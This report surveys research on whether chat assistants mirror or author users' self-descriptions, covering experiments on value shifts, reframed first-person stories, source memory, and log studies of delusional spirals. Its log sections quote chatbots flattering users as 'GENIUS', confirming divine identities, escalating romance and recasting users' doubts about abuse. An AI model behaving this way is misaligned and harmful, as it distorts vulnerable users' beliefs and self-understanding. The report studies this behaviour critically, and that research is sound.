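$OC$ is openness to change, which includes independence and novelty, and $SE$ is self-enhancement, which includes achievement and power. $CO$ is conservation, which includes security and tradition, and $ST$ is self-transcendence, or concern for others. Each is an average rating after subtracting the person's overall average, so that someone who agrees with everything doesn't appear to have strong values. Each multiplier is the number of descriptions used to calculate that average.

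After the conversations, this score had risen 0.31 to 0.43 points more than among people who read the summary (d = 0.37 to 0.51). The three models had similar effects. Most of the change came from higher ratings for self-enhancement, and people did not report caring much less about others. By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the difference from the reading group had shrunk to between -0.06 and +0.08 and was no longer significant.

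Comparison with the reading group rules out the simplest alternative explanations, such as the effect of answering the questions repeatedly or of seeing any AI-written text. But the people who chatted spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma and had to type at least five messages. Some of the shift may have come from thinking harder about a choice between career and family, and a friend who asked good questions might have produced it too. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the shift came from a Western, individualist slant that earlier audits found in such models, but the experiment did not test this.

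How much participants liked or trusted the model did not predict how far they shifted. Their rankings of values did not become detectably more alike, even though the average moved in the same direction with all three models. Chatbots can therefore push everyone in the same direction while people remain as different from one another as before, which is a reason to be cautious about the fear that chatbots will make everyone's self-concept the same.

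If trait ratings behave like value ratings, the shift that Li and colleagues found may also have faded within minutes. The effects of deliberate persuasion can last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Yue Teng and colleagues (2026) in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to shift people's moral judgements changed those judgements for two weeks, while neutral chats did not change them. Telling a user "You are a builder" is more like deliberate persuasion in one respect, since it states a conclusion outright. It is unknown whether being told a conclusion about oneself has as lasting an effect as being told one about a moral question.

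### Whether borrowed words carry the change

If the job-changer starts using the word "builder", using it may change how they see themselves. People tend to remember and judge a subject in line with what they have written about it, as Bem's self-perception theory would also predict. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants wrote their advice before they rated their values, so a model's wording could have influenced what they wrote, which could then have influenced their self-ratings.

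To test for this, the researchers first had to find out whether people reused the models' words at all. Any two texts about moving for a job will probably mention a partner and a salary. So they compared each person's advice both with the messages that person had received and with the messages that the same model had sent to somebody else about the same dilemma:

$$\text{uptake} = \text{overlap}(\text{advice}, \text{own chat}) - \text{overlap}(\text{advice}, \text{other person's chat})$$

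The share of a person's distinct content words that also appeared in the model's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for their own chat than for the other person's. The advice was also closer in meaning to their own chat. The longest shared run averaged only about one and a half content words, so people weren't copying sentences.

This reuse did not statistically explain whose values shifted. A study of this size could have missed a weak connection, but the result does not support the idea that people changed their self-descriptions because they had borrowed the model's words. For the job-changer, it suggests that repeating "builder" and coming to believe it may be fairly separate events, and that someone could also absorb the idea without using the word.

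The uptake measure can overstate the model's part in authoring the advice, because it compares the advice with everything the model wrote, including anything the model had picked up from the participant. Suppose a participant typed that the partner would end up resentful, Claude replied with a question about resentment, and the participant then advised the poster to think about resentment. The measure would count the word as uptake, even though the participant had thought of it first. Some of the measured reuse probably consists of words that participants had introduced themselves.

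The same problem affects a longer study of people discussing their own troubles. In *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models*, Fan and Liu followed 16 adults in China with mild to moderate emotional distress, who talked to Baidu's chatbot Ernie Bot twice a week for four weeks. The overlap between users' wording and the chatbot's rose from 14.8% in the first week to 31.6% in the fourth. Users' references to things the chatbot had said earlier rose from an average of 1.2 to 3.3.

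Fan and Liu report no comparison with other people's conversations. Two parties who return to the same worry eight times will naturally develop a shared vocabulary, and a supportive chatbot repeats many of its user's words. The figures could reflect users adopting the chatbot's framings, the chatbot mirroring theirs, or both.

The participants' diaries better show which ideas came from the chatbot and which came from the participants. In the fourth week, a quarter of the participants wrote that the chatbot had given them a "fresh way" to see a problem, such as treating a conflict at work as a chance to practise being assertive, which sounds like a new framing from the chatbot. Participant 11, who was unsure about their career, said the chatbot kept asking whether they had looked at their challenges from a different angle. They began writing outside the sessions about paths they had never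 considered. In this case, the chatbot seems to have asked a question that the participant answered for themselves. Participant 04 gave much of the credit to typing, which "forced me to organize my thoughts".

Participants' scores on a questionnaire about finding meaning in difficult experiences rose from 23.8 to 28.4. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the increase came from the chatbot, from keeping a diary, or from time passing. People who join a study while distressed often feel better a month later anyway. It is also unclear whether the gain outlasted the conversations, because Fan and Liu write in one place that the second questionnaire took place two weeks after the last chat and in another that it took place during the fourth week.

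They also found that people who saw the chatbot as more empathic shared more of its wording (r = 0.44, reported p = 0.04). With 16 people, a correlation of that size would give a p-value of about 0.09 on the usual two-sided test, so this is only weak evidence. A few participants continued to find the chatbot's empathy formulaic, or to see it as merely "a structured prompt that keeps me talking".

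### Stories rewritten in the first person

In *Rewriting the Self*, Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues (2026) came closest to studying self-narratives supplied by an AI. In the summer of 2024, they asked 28 people, all but one graduate students, to write about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then rewrote each account using cognitive reframing, a therapeutic technique that replaces harsh interpretations with more balanced ones. The rewrites stayed in the first person, so participants read statements beginning with "I" that they had not written.

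GPT-4o rewrote one participant's account to say, "My tendency to question everything can be seen as an area for growth". She regarded the first part of the text, including the habit of questioning everything, as a restatement of what she had written. She called the later, more positive part a reframing and said it felt like feedback from an "inspired self". In her view, GPT-4o had repeated a trait she had described and added an interpretation of it.

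Participants rated their own text first and the rewritten one afterwards. They also rated their emotions at both points.

| Measure | Scale | Average change | Most common result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text fits my current self | 1–5 | -1.29 | 68% gave a lower rating |
| Text fits the self I aspire to | 1–5 | +0.61 | 54% gave a higher rating |
| Text feels like my own | 1–5 | -1.93 | 79% gave a lower rating |
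| Negative emotion | 1–5 | -0.61 | 61% felt less |
| Emotional intensity | 1–10 | -1.39 | 75% felt less |

The fall in ownership is unsurprising, since people were comparing their own writing with text they hadn't written. More interestingly, many found the new text closer to the person they wanted to be and further from the person they were. An assistant's framing can apparently appeal to people and still feel untrue. When a user says they like the label "builder", it is therefore hard to tell whether they think it describes them or hope it will.

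The gap encouraged some participants. One read that their problems at work were a chance to grow into bigger roles, and said they could see themselves developing in that direction. The gap made things worse for others. A participant whose visa status prevented him from visiting his family felt, reading the text, that he was expected to take steps he couldn't take. Another said the positivity made "my dark side seem even darker".

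After giving their ratings, participants could edit the text while explaining their choices to the researchers. They mainly toned down assertive or overly positive language and corrected misreadings. One changed a sentence saying they "commit" to embracing their identity and values, because it sounded more certain than they felt. Another corrected an account of a five-hour meeting, which they said the model had misinterpreted. A third objected to the tone of a line about rejoining the academic community, saying it was "not a way in which I would write things". Another complained that the rewriting had smoothed over the "jagged parts" of her story and given it a happy ending.

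These edits fit the finding that people who have a chance to respond resist descriptions that contradict how they see themselves. But the participants had an editing tool and a researcher on Zoom asking what they thought. Someone using a chatbot alone may not check its reply as closely.

People could also accept one part of a rewritten story and reject another. Participant 16 had written about a past relationship, and GPT-4o's version used the word "beneficial". She said she hadn't thought about the relationship that way before and that the word helped her reflect. This is a fairly clear case of a user welcoming a framing that came from the model, although the word described a relationship and not directly what kind of person she was. But she asked "Why are you trying to be me?" when the text went on to propose solutions in sentences beginning with "I".

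Participant 8 would accept suggestions written in a different voice, as long as it "doesn't pretend to be me". This suggests that some users would find "You are a builder" easier to reject than "I am a builder". An assistant might well write the second version if the job-changer asked for help with a cover letter. The job-changer may also be less inclined to object to it in a cover letter, where exaggeration is normal.

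Other participants reacted in the opposite way to text written in the first person. One said the suggestions felt as though they were "really coming from me", and another, who had met judgemental mental health professionals, felt less judged when the text read like his own thoughts. Participant 19 compared GPT-4o to a mirror that reflected his thoughts and feelings "in a different way". Yang and colleagues use "mirror" for this experience, which tended to occur when the new text was close to what people already thought. Because users can feel mirrored by a statement they never made, their impression that the assistant only reflected them is poor evidence of who introduced a framing.

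The study had no comparison group and no follow-up. A well-written reframing by a friend might have had the same effects, and nobody knows whether Participant 16 still thought of her relationship as beneficial a month later. The participants also reported no current mental health diagnosis or treatment, so the results may not apply to people in serious distress.

### Forgetting whose idea it was

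Yang and colleagues' participants could see the rewritten text and knew AI had produced it. A user who thinks about a framing weeks later may have neither the text nor a clear memory of the conversation. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) tested how well people remember which ideas came from AI in *The AI Memory Gap*.

The 184 participants, from the United States and Britain, thought up solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the oceans. Each person produced 40 ideas of a few words each, half alone and half with a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 mini. When they used the chatbot, they had to copy and paste its idea. They then wrote a sentence explaining each idea, again using the chatbot for half.

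About a week later, participants saw the finished sentences again, mixed with some they had never seen. For each one they remembered working on, they said whether the idea, and then the sentence, had been their own or had come with AI support. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the second session would test their memory.

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
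|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the chatbot had supplied the idea and the person had written the sentence, people correctly identified where the idea came from only 37.7% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two possible answers. More often than not, they believed the chatbot's idea was their own.

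In those cases, participants rated their confidence in the idea's source at about 80 out of 100 on average, and they were no more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The choice blindness experiments relied on deception, but here participants mistook the source after a week without being deceived.

Psychologists who study source memory attribute such errors to the way people work out where a memory came from. Memories don't reliably include their source, so people infer it from what else they remember, such as where they were, how the idea looked on the page and how much effort it took. When those clues are weak, they go by how familiar or easy the idea feels. Someone who has thought about an idea and put it into their own words remembers that effort, and can easily mistake it for the effort of coming up with the idea.

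The test may have encouraged this because it showed people the final sentence but not the original idea, so those who had written the sentence saw their own style. More than half the participants said that style, grammar or length had sometimes helped them decide. Someone looking back on a self-description would have the same clue, though, because they would usually remember it in their own words.

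This suggests how users could come to feel that a framing the assistant supplied was their own. Suppose the assistant tells the job-changer "You are a builder" and then asks when they first noticed it. They write three paragraphs about setting up a booking system at a clinic and how flat they felt once it worked. A month later they may remember the clinic, the flatness and the effort of finding the right words, but not the assistant's four-word remark. If so, they would be sincere in saying "I've realised I'm a builder", because they would believe they had reached the insight alone.

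It would also explain why people disowned Yang and colleagues' rewritten stories but claimed Zindulka and colleagues' pasted ideas as their own. Yang and colleagues' participants judged the model's final wording at once, whereas Zindulka and colleagues' participants wrote the final words themselves and judged them after a week. An assistant that supplies a short framing and lets the user develop it may therefore leave the user feeling more ownership than one that writes the whole story.

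That is an inference from two different experiments, and there are reasons to doubt it. Zindulka and colleagues asked about public problems, and the source of a remark about oneself may be much easier to remember. Many adults can quote what a teacher said about them when they were ten. Forty ideas in one session are also easier to mix up than a single label. On the other hand, people may forget that a label came from someone else if it fits what they already half believe, because it doesn't surprise them. The researchers also tested memory for the source rather than the feeling of ownership. A person can know that a friend gave them a nickname and still feel that it is theirs.

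Forgetting the source could matter even if the label is accurate. The job-changer has good reason to take "builder" lightly while they remember that it came from an assistant that had read one sentence about them, but they lose that reason once they think they worked it out for themselves.

People also made the opposite mistake. When they had thought of an idea themselves and the chatbot had written the sentence, they credited the chatbot with the idea 36% of the time. Someone changing jobs who had called themselves a builder for years, and then let an assistant write their profile, might later believe that the assistant had suggested that description. Asking users afterwards who came up with a self-description could therefore mislead researchers in either direction, unless they can check the answer against the conversation.

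## What conversation logs show about who starts and who follows

In the experiments on self-descriptions, people did an assigned task with a chatbot for a short time. Conversation logs show what happens when people talk to an assistant about their own lives for as long as they like. Two log studies from 2026 bear on who supplies the user's self-narrative, and their findings at first seem to conflict.

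*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) draws on the chats of 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The chatbots repeatedly made what users told them sound more important. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude. In conversations that risked distorting a user's view of reality, Claude mostly confirmed what the user already believed.

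| | Moore and colleagues | Sharma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19 who reported harm | A random sample of Claude.ai use |
| Material | 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations | 1.5 million conversations from 12–19 December 2025 |
| Main model | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Unit rated | Each message | Each conversation |
| Rater | A language model | A language model |

### Summaries that add significance

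Many of Moore's participants came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots. Some had appeared in news stories, and one died by suicide. Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine involved discussions of AI sentience.

The researchers wrote 28 codes for what a single message might contain, 18 for the chatbot's messages and 10 for the user's. The codes cover sycophancy, affection, delusional content, self-harm and violence, and the user's mental health. For example, one code marks chatbot messages that explain away counterevidence, and another marks user messages that express isolation. A message can have several codes.

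Two of the codes come close to the boundary between mirroring and authoring. "Reflective summary" covers messages that restate what the user said, and its definition excludes interpretations that add new content. "Grand significance" covers claims that the user, or an idea in the chat, has historical, cosmic or spiritual importance. The codebook's example includes the line "You birthed the age of conscious emergence." Ordinary compliments don't count, so "You are a builder" would probably get neither code. (One chatbot in the logs did call its user a "master builder", in a romance that the pair conducted largely in obscure metaphors.)

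On average, 37.5% of the chatbot messages in a participant's logs ascribed grand significance and 36.3% were reflective summaries. These figures average the 19 participants' separate rates, so the one participant who accounts for 31% of all messages doesn't dominate the result. Counting every message equally gives about 36% and 37%, so neither type was clearly more common.

Moore and colleagues also report that more than 70% of chatbot messages were sycophantic. That total includes the reflective summaries. A therapist's simple reflection would fit the same definition, so some of those messages may simply mirror the user.

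The researchers noticed that chatbots often rephrased what a user had said and then extended it into something grand. One user recalled discussing whether an AI's inability to feel stillness might prevent it from being sentient. The chatbot offered to explore this further because it was "a huge potential angle in both AI research and philosophy". Another chatbot told its user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP".

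A reply like this starts by mirroring the user and then goes further. Whether it counts as authoring depends on how important the user already thought the idea was, and someone who has spent weeks on a theory of consciousness presumably thinks it matters. The code also doesn't separate praise for an idea from claims about the person who had it. "This could change physics" and "You were born to change physics" both count as grand significance, but only the second is an identity framing.

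### How reliable the codes are

A language model coded the messages. For each one, it received a code's definition and the three preceding messages, then returned a reason, supporting quotations and a score from 0 to 10. A message counted if it reached the cutoff, which was 7 for most codes and 9 for the rest.

To check the model's labels, seven of the researchers judged 560 messages, with three people judging each one. For every code, the test set had ten messages that the model had flagged and ten chosen at random. The people agreed with one another fairly well (a kappa of 0.613), and the model agreed with their majority view almost as well (0.566). The model erred mainly by flagging too much, marking 116 messages that the majority rejected and missing only eight that the majority accepted.

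Agreement was much worse for grand significance. The model flagged 13 of the 20 test messages, and a majority of the human raters confirmed only four of those. If that proportion held across all the logs, the true rate would be closer to 12% than 37.5%, though 13 messages are far too few to settle it. The human raters also disagreed with each other (kappa = 0.167). For reflective summaries, the majority confirmed only three of the nine that the model flagged.

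One of the disputed messages was about a user's painting, which apparently had the user at its centre. The chatbot called them "an artist, a lover, a divine feminine soul". The model and one person coded this as grand significance, and two people did not. Moore and colleagues think those two were mistaken, which seems right, so some of the disagreement reflects human error. But if trained raters can't agree on whether this is a grand claim, the exact percentage doesn't deserve much weight. The qualitative finding is safer, because the quoted replies plainly go beyond what the users had said.

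### What follows within three messages

The researchers also looked at the order of events. They took every message with a given code and checked whether some other code appeared at least once in the next three messages. They then compared this with how often they would expect to see that code in any three messages:

$$\text{baseline} = 1 - (1 - p)^3$$

Here $p$ is the share of all messages with the code. If a code appears in 10% of messages, the baseline is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%.

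Romantic interest is the clearest example. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was "7.4x more likely" to do the same within three messages and "3.9x more likely" to claim or imply that it was sentient. These figures are odds ratios, so "more likely" overstates the change in probability. With a baseline probability of 30%, an odds ratio of 7.4 means a rise to about 76%.

The chatbots readily followed a user's lead, but this analysis starts from the user's message, so it can't show who first spoke of love. Once a romance is under way, both parties declare it repeatedly, and almost any declaration will soon be followed by another. Across all the logs, chatbots sent 45,086 romantic messages and users sent 24,678. The chatbots evidently did more than return each declaration once, although their longer messages may have had more room for endearments.

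Conversations also tended to continue longer after a chatbot had ascribed grand significance to something. Perhaps people keep talking to a chatbot that tells them their ideas matter, but it is just as possible that people already absorbed in a conversation prompt more of these remarks. Moore and colleagues don't claim to know which is true.

### How often Claude risked distorting users' beliefs

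Very few people have conversations like those. Sharma and colleagues studied how often an ordinary conversation might leave someone with false beliefs, with value judgements that aren't really theirs, or with actions that don't fit their values. They rate the risk of false beliefs, which they call "reality distortion potential", from none to severe. The risk is mild when an assistant lets a wrong statistic pass and severe when it confirms a delusion.

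To protect users' privacy, Claude models screened and rated the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. More than 95% of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human rater's, but this is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels.

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Signs of actual distortion appeared in 0.048%, or about one in 2,100. A conversation counted as actual distortion only if the user showed they had adopted a false belief, for instance by writing "you've opened my eyes" or by reporting something they had done because of it. Some users had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions.

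Sharma and colleagues consider the rate of actual distortion a lower bound, because people can believe something or act on it without telling the assistant. Errors by the rating model could make the figure too high or too low. Even at these low rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential, if its assistant behaved like Claude and its users resembled Claude's.

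The rates were much higher in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% on health and wellness, had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion. The figure was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use. The 8% is not directly comparable with the 0.076%, because it includes moderate cases and all three kinds of distortion. Still, the 8% suggests that averages over all conversations understate the risk for someone like the job-changer, who is asking about their life.

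Distortion was also more common among users who treated Claude as an authority or had become attached to it. This fits Swann and Ely's finding that a confident speaker can influence someone who is unsure of themselves, though the attachment may have resulted from the conversation as much as it contributed to the distortion.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply around June 2025. New Claude models had come out shortly before, but the researchers could not tell whether the rise came from changes in the models, the users or the kind of person who leaves a rating.

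### Users who bring the belief

Sharma and colleagues looked more closely at 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. An algorithm grouped short descriptions of the conversations into 132 clusters, and a language model summarised each cluster and coded the summaries. The results are therefore based on summaries of summaries, which the researchers found did not always match the underlying conversations perfectly.

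Most often, Claude validated something the user believed. Less often, it gave precise answers about things nobody could know, such as the percentage chance that an ex-partner would return. It sometimes diagnosed people who weren't there, as in "he is clearly a narcissist", and it rarely made up facts. Other people's thoughts and feelings were the most common subject, but a substantial share of the conversations also covered the user's self-concept, identity and abilities.

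Users typically asked Claude to confirm a belief, Claude did so, and they returned with a bigger one. Few tested the belief against anything else. In most of these conversations, the potential for distortion grew over time.

In one cluster, users wrote that they were prophets, shamans or God, and Claude replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "YOU ARE". On that description, the users supplied the identity and Claude enthusiastically mirrored it. Such conversations support the view that the main danger is the AI agreeing with the user, as Osler argued about Jaswant Singh Chail.

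Other clusters are harder to read that way. In one, users started with spiritual questions and ended up claiming to be time-travellers or "Galactic Commanders". At some point, either the user or Claude must have turned the questions into an identity. The summary attributes the escalation to the users, but it also describes Claude elaborating on each claim in detail.

The summary of another cluster, which the researchers found while studying value judgements, describes Claude making "definitive pronouncements" about users' divine identities, past lives and cosmic missions. Users accepted these, including the idea that they were "starseeds", or souls from elsewhere in the universe. This sounds like authoring, although according to the same summary, the users had been seeking validation for extraordinary claims.

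The cluster closest to the job-changer's situation is much less dramatic. Users asked about their spending, gaming, dating or careers, and Claude told them which of their habits were healthy and which weren't. They often answered "you're right" and, at least within the conversation, adopted Claude's language as their own standard. The framing seems to have come largely from Claude, but the users had asked for a verdict, and many of the verdicts may have been sensible.

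### Why the two studies disagree less than they seem to

Claude appeared to mirror its users, while GPT-4o appeared to write new stories for them. Much of this contrast comes from how the two teams sorted what they found, though the models may well have differed too.

Suppose a user writes that they have found a pattern in the prime numbers, and the assistant answers that this is a breakthrough by a genius. This would count as sycophantic validation in Sharma's scheme, because the assistant endorses the user's claim, and as grand significance in Moore's, because the assistant presents the claim as historic. Both descriptions are correct. One of Sharma's clusters contains almost exactly this exchange, in which users start out somewhat unsure of their theories and Claude calls the theories "GENIUS" and "PhD-LEVEL".

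"Fabrication" in Sharma's scheme is also narrower than authoring, because it covers only false information, such as an invented source. Telling the job-changer "You are a builder" would not count. The finding that fabrication was rare therefore does not show how often Claude introduced identity framings.

An assistant can also introduce its own framing while appearing to validate the user. In a cluster of conversations about unhappy marriages, users sometimes corrected Claude or said they had mixed feelings about their spouse, and Claude typically treated this as a sign that they were minimising abuse. The users had described their marriages, but the idea that they couldn't see their own situation clearly apparently came from Claude. Some of them may have been minimising abuse, but Claude still answered a doubt by reinterpreting the person who raised it, as ChatGPT did when Allan Brooks mentioned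 his lack of schooling.

Together, the studies suggest that users usually bring the subject and often the first version of the claim. The assistant then agrees, and often makes the claim larger, more certain or more about the user. On that reading, the model mostly elaborates on what the user said rather than inventing a life story, but a long series of elaborations can produce an account very different from the user's first version.

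### Who leads from one message to the next

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the logs of the same 19 people in *The Dynamics of Delusion* to ask whether the user or the chatbot tends to drive a delusion. One theory is that the user and chatbot reinforce each other, as in *folie à deux*, the old psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share. A rival theory is that the user's beliefs would have developed in much the same way without the chatbot. People have long worked radio and television into their delusions, and few would say that either caused the illness.

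The researchers labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. This was true of 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. They then predicted each message from everything that had come before it. For a user's message, the model was

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \alpha + \beta_{\text{bot}}\, z_{\text{bot}} + \beta_{\text{self}}\, z_{\text{self}}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the message endorses a delusion and $\alpha$ is that user's starting level. The two $z$ terms keep a running total of influence, one from the chatbot's earlier delusional messages and one from the user's own. Each delusional message adds to a total, and its contribution then fades at a steady rate. The $\beta$ terms set how strongly each total counts. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages.

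Removing the chatbot's influence on the user from the model made it fit the logs much worse ($\chi^2 = 2988$, with three degrees of freedom). The chatbot's messages helped predict what the user would write next, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages.

| Influence | Initial strength ($\beta$) | Half-life, in turns | Average accumulated influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
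| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A delusional message from a user strongly affected the chatbot's reply, but the effect faded almost immediately. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker but lasted longer. The largest accumulated influence by far was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. It averaged 1.09 on this scale, which means that a chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next one would be delusional.

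Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that keeps turning after a push, because it builds on its own earlier replies. This suggests that when a conversation casts the user as "chosen", who said it first may matter less than whether the chatbot keeps saying it after the user changes the subject. The researchers recommend testing both whether chatbots avoid bad replies and whether they can recover after giving one.

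The model shows that one kind of message tends to come before another, but not that one causes the other. If a conversation turns to AI consciousness, both parties will probably start sending messages that count as delusional, and each will seem to be influencing the other. The language model that labelled each message also had the previous three as context, so a wild claim by the chatbot might have made the user's next message look more delusional than it was.

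The labels also treat all delusions alike. If the chatbot says it is sentient and the user then says that the government is watching them, the model counts this as possible influence, even though the two claims are barely related. Many of the delusions were also about the chatbot, so they are only indirectly part of the user's self-narrative. Mehta and colleagues use "mirroring" for the user's influence on the chatbot, whatever the chatbot's message contains, so some of that "mirroring" would count as elaboration or authoring in this report.

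Everyday conversations with a chatbot may have no single leader. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) describes chats with a human-like chatbot as a negotiation that starts afresh with each turn. The chatbot might open by asking how a meeting went. The user can answer briefly, hint at another subject or reply with nonsense, and the chatbot can then press its question or drop it. The user always decides when the conversation begins and ends, but control over its direction passes back and forth.

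### Escalation through agreement alone

A user's belief can escalate even if the assistant never states a view of its own. The Decoder reported on a simulation in which an idealised user and a chatbot discuss an uncertain question, such as whether vaccinations are safe. In each round the user states an opinion, the chatbot picks some relevant data to present, and the user updates their belief by the standard rules of probability. A sycophantic chatbot always picks the data that best supports the opinion the user just stated.

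The simulation included 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was sycophantic in only 10% of rounds, the user spiralled into a confident false belief significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. The simulated user was perfectly rational, so the spiral did not depend on vulnerability or poor reasoning.

The simulated user, however, changed their mind because the chatbot supplied evidence. A reply that only said "You see yourself as a quitter" would give a rational person no new information, though real people may still take it as agreement. An assistant that listed three occasions on which the user gave up would be supplying evidence, as the simulated chatbot did. The simulation also concerned a question with a factual answer, which "Am I a quitter?" may not have.

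### Where each claim began

Neither log study recorded who first stated each identity claim. To do that, a coder would have to trace each claim, such as "I am a prophet", back to its first appearance. Moore's codes classify what a message contains but don't connect one message's claim to another's. Sharma's summaries describe what users and Claude did over a whole conversation, and most don't specify who went first.

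Even a complete transcript of a conversation may not show where an idea started. Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately, so a user who opens by claiming to be a prophet looks like the source of the idea. The user may have got it from Claude in an earlier conversation, or from another company's chatbot. Some users did cite other AI systems as further proof of their cosmic roles.

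The opposite mistake is possible in Moore's logs. ChatGPT exports can contain several versions of a conversation because users edit their messages and ask for new replies. The researchers kept one version of each conversation and left out hidden material, such as instructions and context that ChatGPT received but didn't display. If that material included a note that the user thinks of themselves as a healer, a reply calling them a healer would seem to introduce that description.

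The people in Moore's study had come forward because something went badly wrong, and two of them sent nearly half of the messages. The study had no comparison group of contented users, so nobody can tell from these logs whether GPT-4o ascribed grand significance less often to people who didn't take it seriously.

A larger collection of cases has the same weakness. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, about half of them by relatives, partners or friends of the person affected. Clinicians judged that 102 of the accounts described delusions, most often grandiose, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those.

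That 49% is probably too low, because the form had no question about validation and people wrote only what occurred to them. The clinicians did not record who had raised the belief first, and the accounts might not have been a reliable guide to this anyway, because a relative usually hasn't read the whole conversation and the user may misremember whose idea it was.

Sharma's sample is far more representative, but only of Claude users in one week of December 2025. The analysis of mechanisms also began with conversations that seemed likely to distort someone's beliefs. If Claude told a thousand people changing jobs that week that they were "builders", and most found it mildly encouraging, few of those conversations would have been among the 7,200.

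## How to measure where a framing came from

The log studies counted grand, flattering or delusional messages, but did not trace each claim about a user back to whoever made it first. In a short chat, anyone can do that by scrolling up. For thousands of long conversations, researchers need a procedure that two people could follow separately and get much the same answer. It might have seven steps:

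1. Extract every identity framing about the user, whoever said it.
2. Merge framings that mean the same thing.
3. Find the first mention of each one.
4. If the assistant mentioned it first, check whether the user's earlier words state or imply it.
5. Record whether the user asked for it.
6. Look for later uses of the framing by the user.
7. Ask the user to describe themselves again after a delay.

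### Extracting and merging framings

Coders should copy out the exact words that contain a framing, so that someone else can check the coding. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of comments by AI agents that posed as people online, requires this and forbids coders to infer an identity that a comment neither states nor clearly implies. But its list consists of identities such as race, religion, age, trauma history and professional role. "You are a builder" fits none of these unless the coder takes it for an occupation, and "You go where something needs building" doesn't name a category. A list for self-narratives would have to include traits, metaphors, motives and life themes.

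Language models can do some of the annotation. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to annotate identity statements in chatbot conversations and found 21 errors in 540 decisions (90 conversations, six categories each), or about 4%. But if most conversations contain nothing in most categories, a model could do almost as well by never reporting anything. The share of real framings that the model misses would be more informative.

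Merging is riskier because it can change the answer without anyone noticing. Suppose the user says "I like starting things" and the assistant later says "You are a builder". If coders treat these as one framing, they credit it to the user and miss what the assistant added. If they treat every rewording as new, they count "builder", "maker" and "someone who creates" as three framings from the assistant instead of one. Software that compares texts by meaning doesn't fully solve this, since it can rate "I'm a quitter" and "I'm no quitter" as very similar.

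One workable rule is to count two framings as the same only if a person who accepted the first would have no reason to reject the second. Many people like starting things but have never thought of themselves as builders, so "you like starting things" and "you're a builder" would stay separate. Coders will still disagree, so a study should report its results under both a stricter and a looser rule.

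### The first mention and what came before it

Once the merging is done, finding the first mention is mostly mechanical, but text that the user pasted in needs care. If the job-changer shares a reference letter that calls them "a natural builder", the phrase appears in the user's message, but a former manager wrote it. It still counts as coming from the user's side, because the assistant didn't introduce it. Coders also need to see uploaded files, or they will credit the assistant with framings it read there.

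Checking whether the user implied a framing takes much more judgement. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes instructions that could help. Under these instructions, a language model infers the user's attributes from the user's messages alone and gives each a confidence score. A score of 0.9 or more means the user stated the attribute or made it very clear, 0.6 to 0.89 means they clearly implied it or hinted at it repeatedly, and a lower score means the support is weak or speculative. A study of where framings came from could count a framing as elaboration if it scores 0.6 or more and as authoring if it scores less.

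That cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, because the scores are the model's own estimates and nobody has shown that they match how often people meant what the model inferred. The instructions also encourage the model to infer as much as possible. A coder who already knows that the assistant said "builder" can probably find some support for it in three job changes, so it would be better to hide the label. The coder would read only the user's earlier messages and list what they imply, and someone else would check whether "builder" is on the list.

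The result also depends on how much of the conversation the coder sees. Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how well the user's messages supported ChatGPT's stored notes, from 1 (unsupported) to 5 (directly stated). The average was 3.4 when GPT-4o was given only the message that triggered the note, and 4.11 when it was also given the user's earlier messages in the same conversation. A coder who looks back only one message will therefore credit the assistant with some framings that the user supplied earlier.

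Some cases will stay unclear. When coders of motivational interviewing are in doubt, they choose the simpler code, but here it would be more honest to keep an "unclear" category and calculate the results twice, counting those cases once as supplied by the assistant and once as reflected from the user.

Coders should record whether the user asked for a framing separately from who thought of it, because a request doesn't change where the framing came from. They can easily miss a request if the user wrote "be brutally honest with me" forty messages earlier, or in standing instructions that don't appear in the log. Requests also differ, since a user who writes "What does this say about me?" is asking for an opinion of themselves, while one who writes "Help me with this cover letter" is asking for a flattering description that neither the user nor the assistant has to believe.

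### What the user does with it

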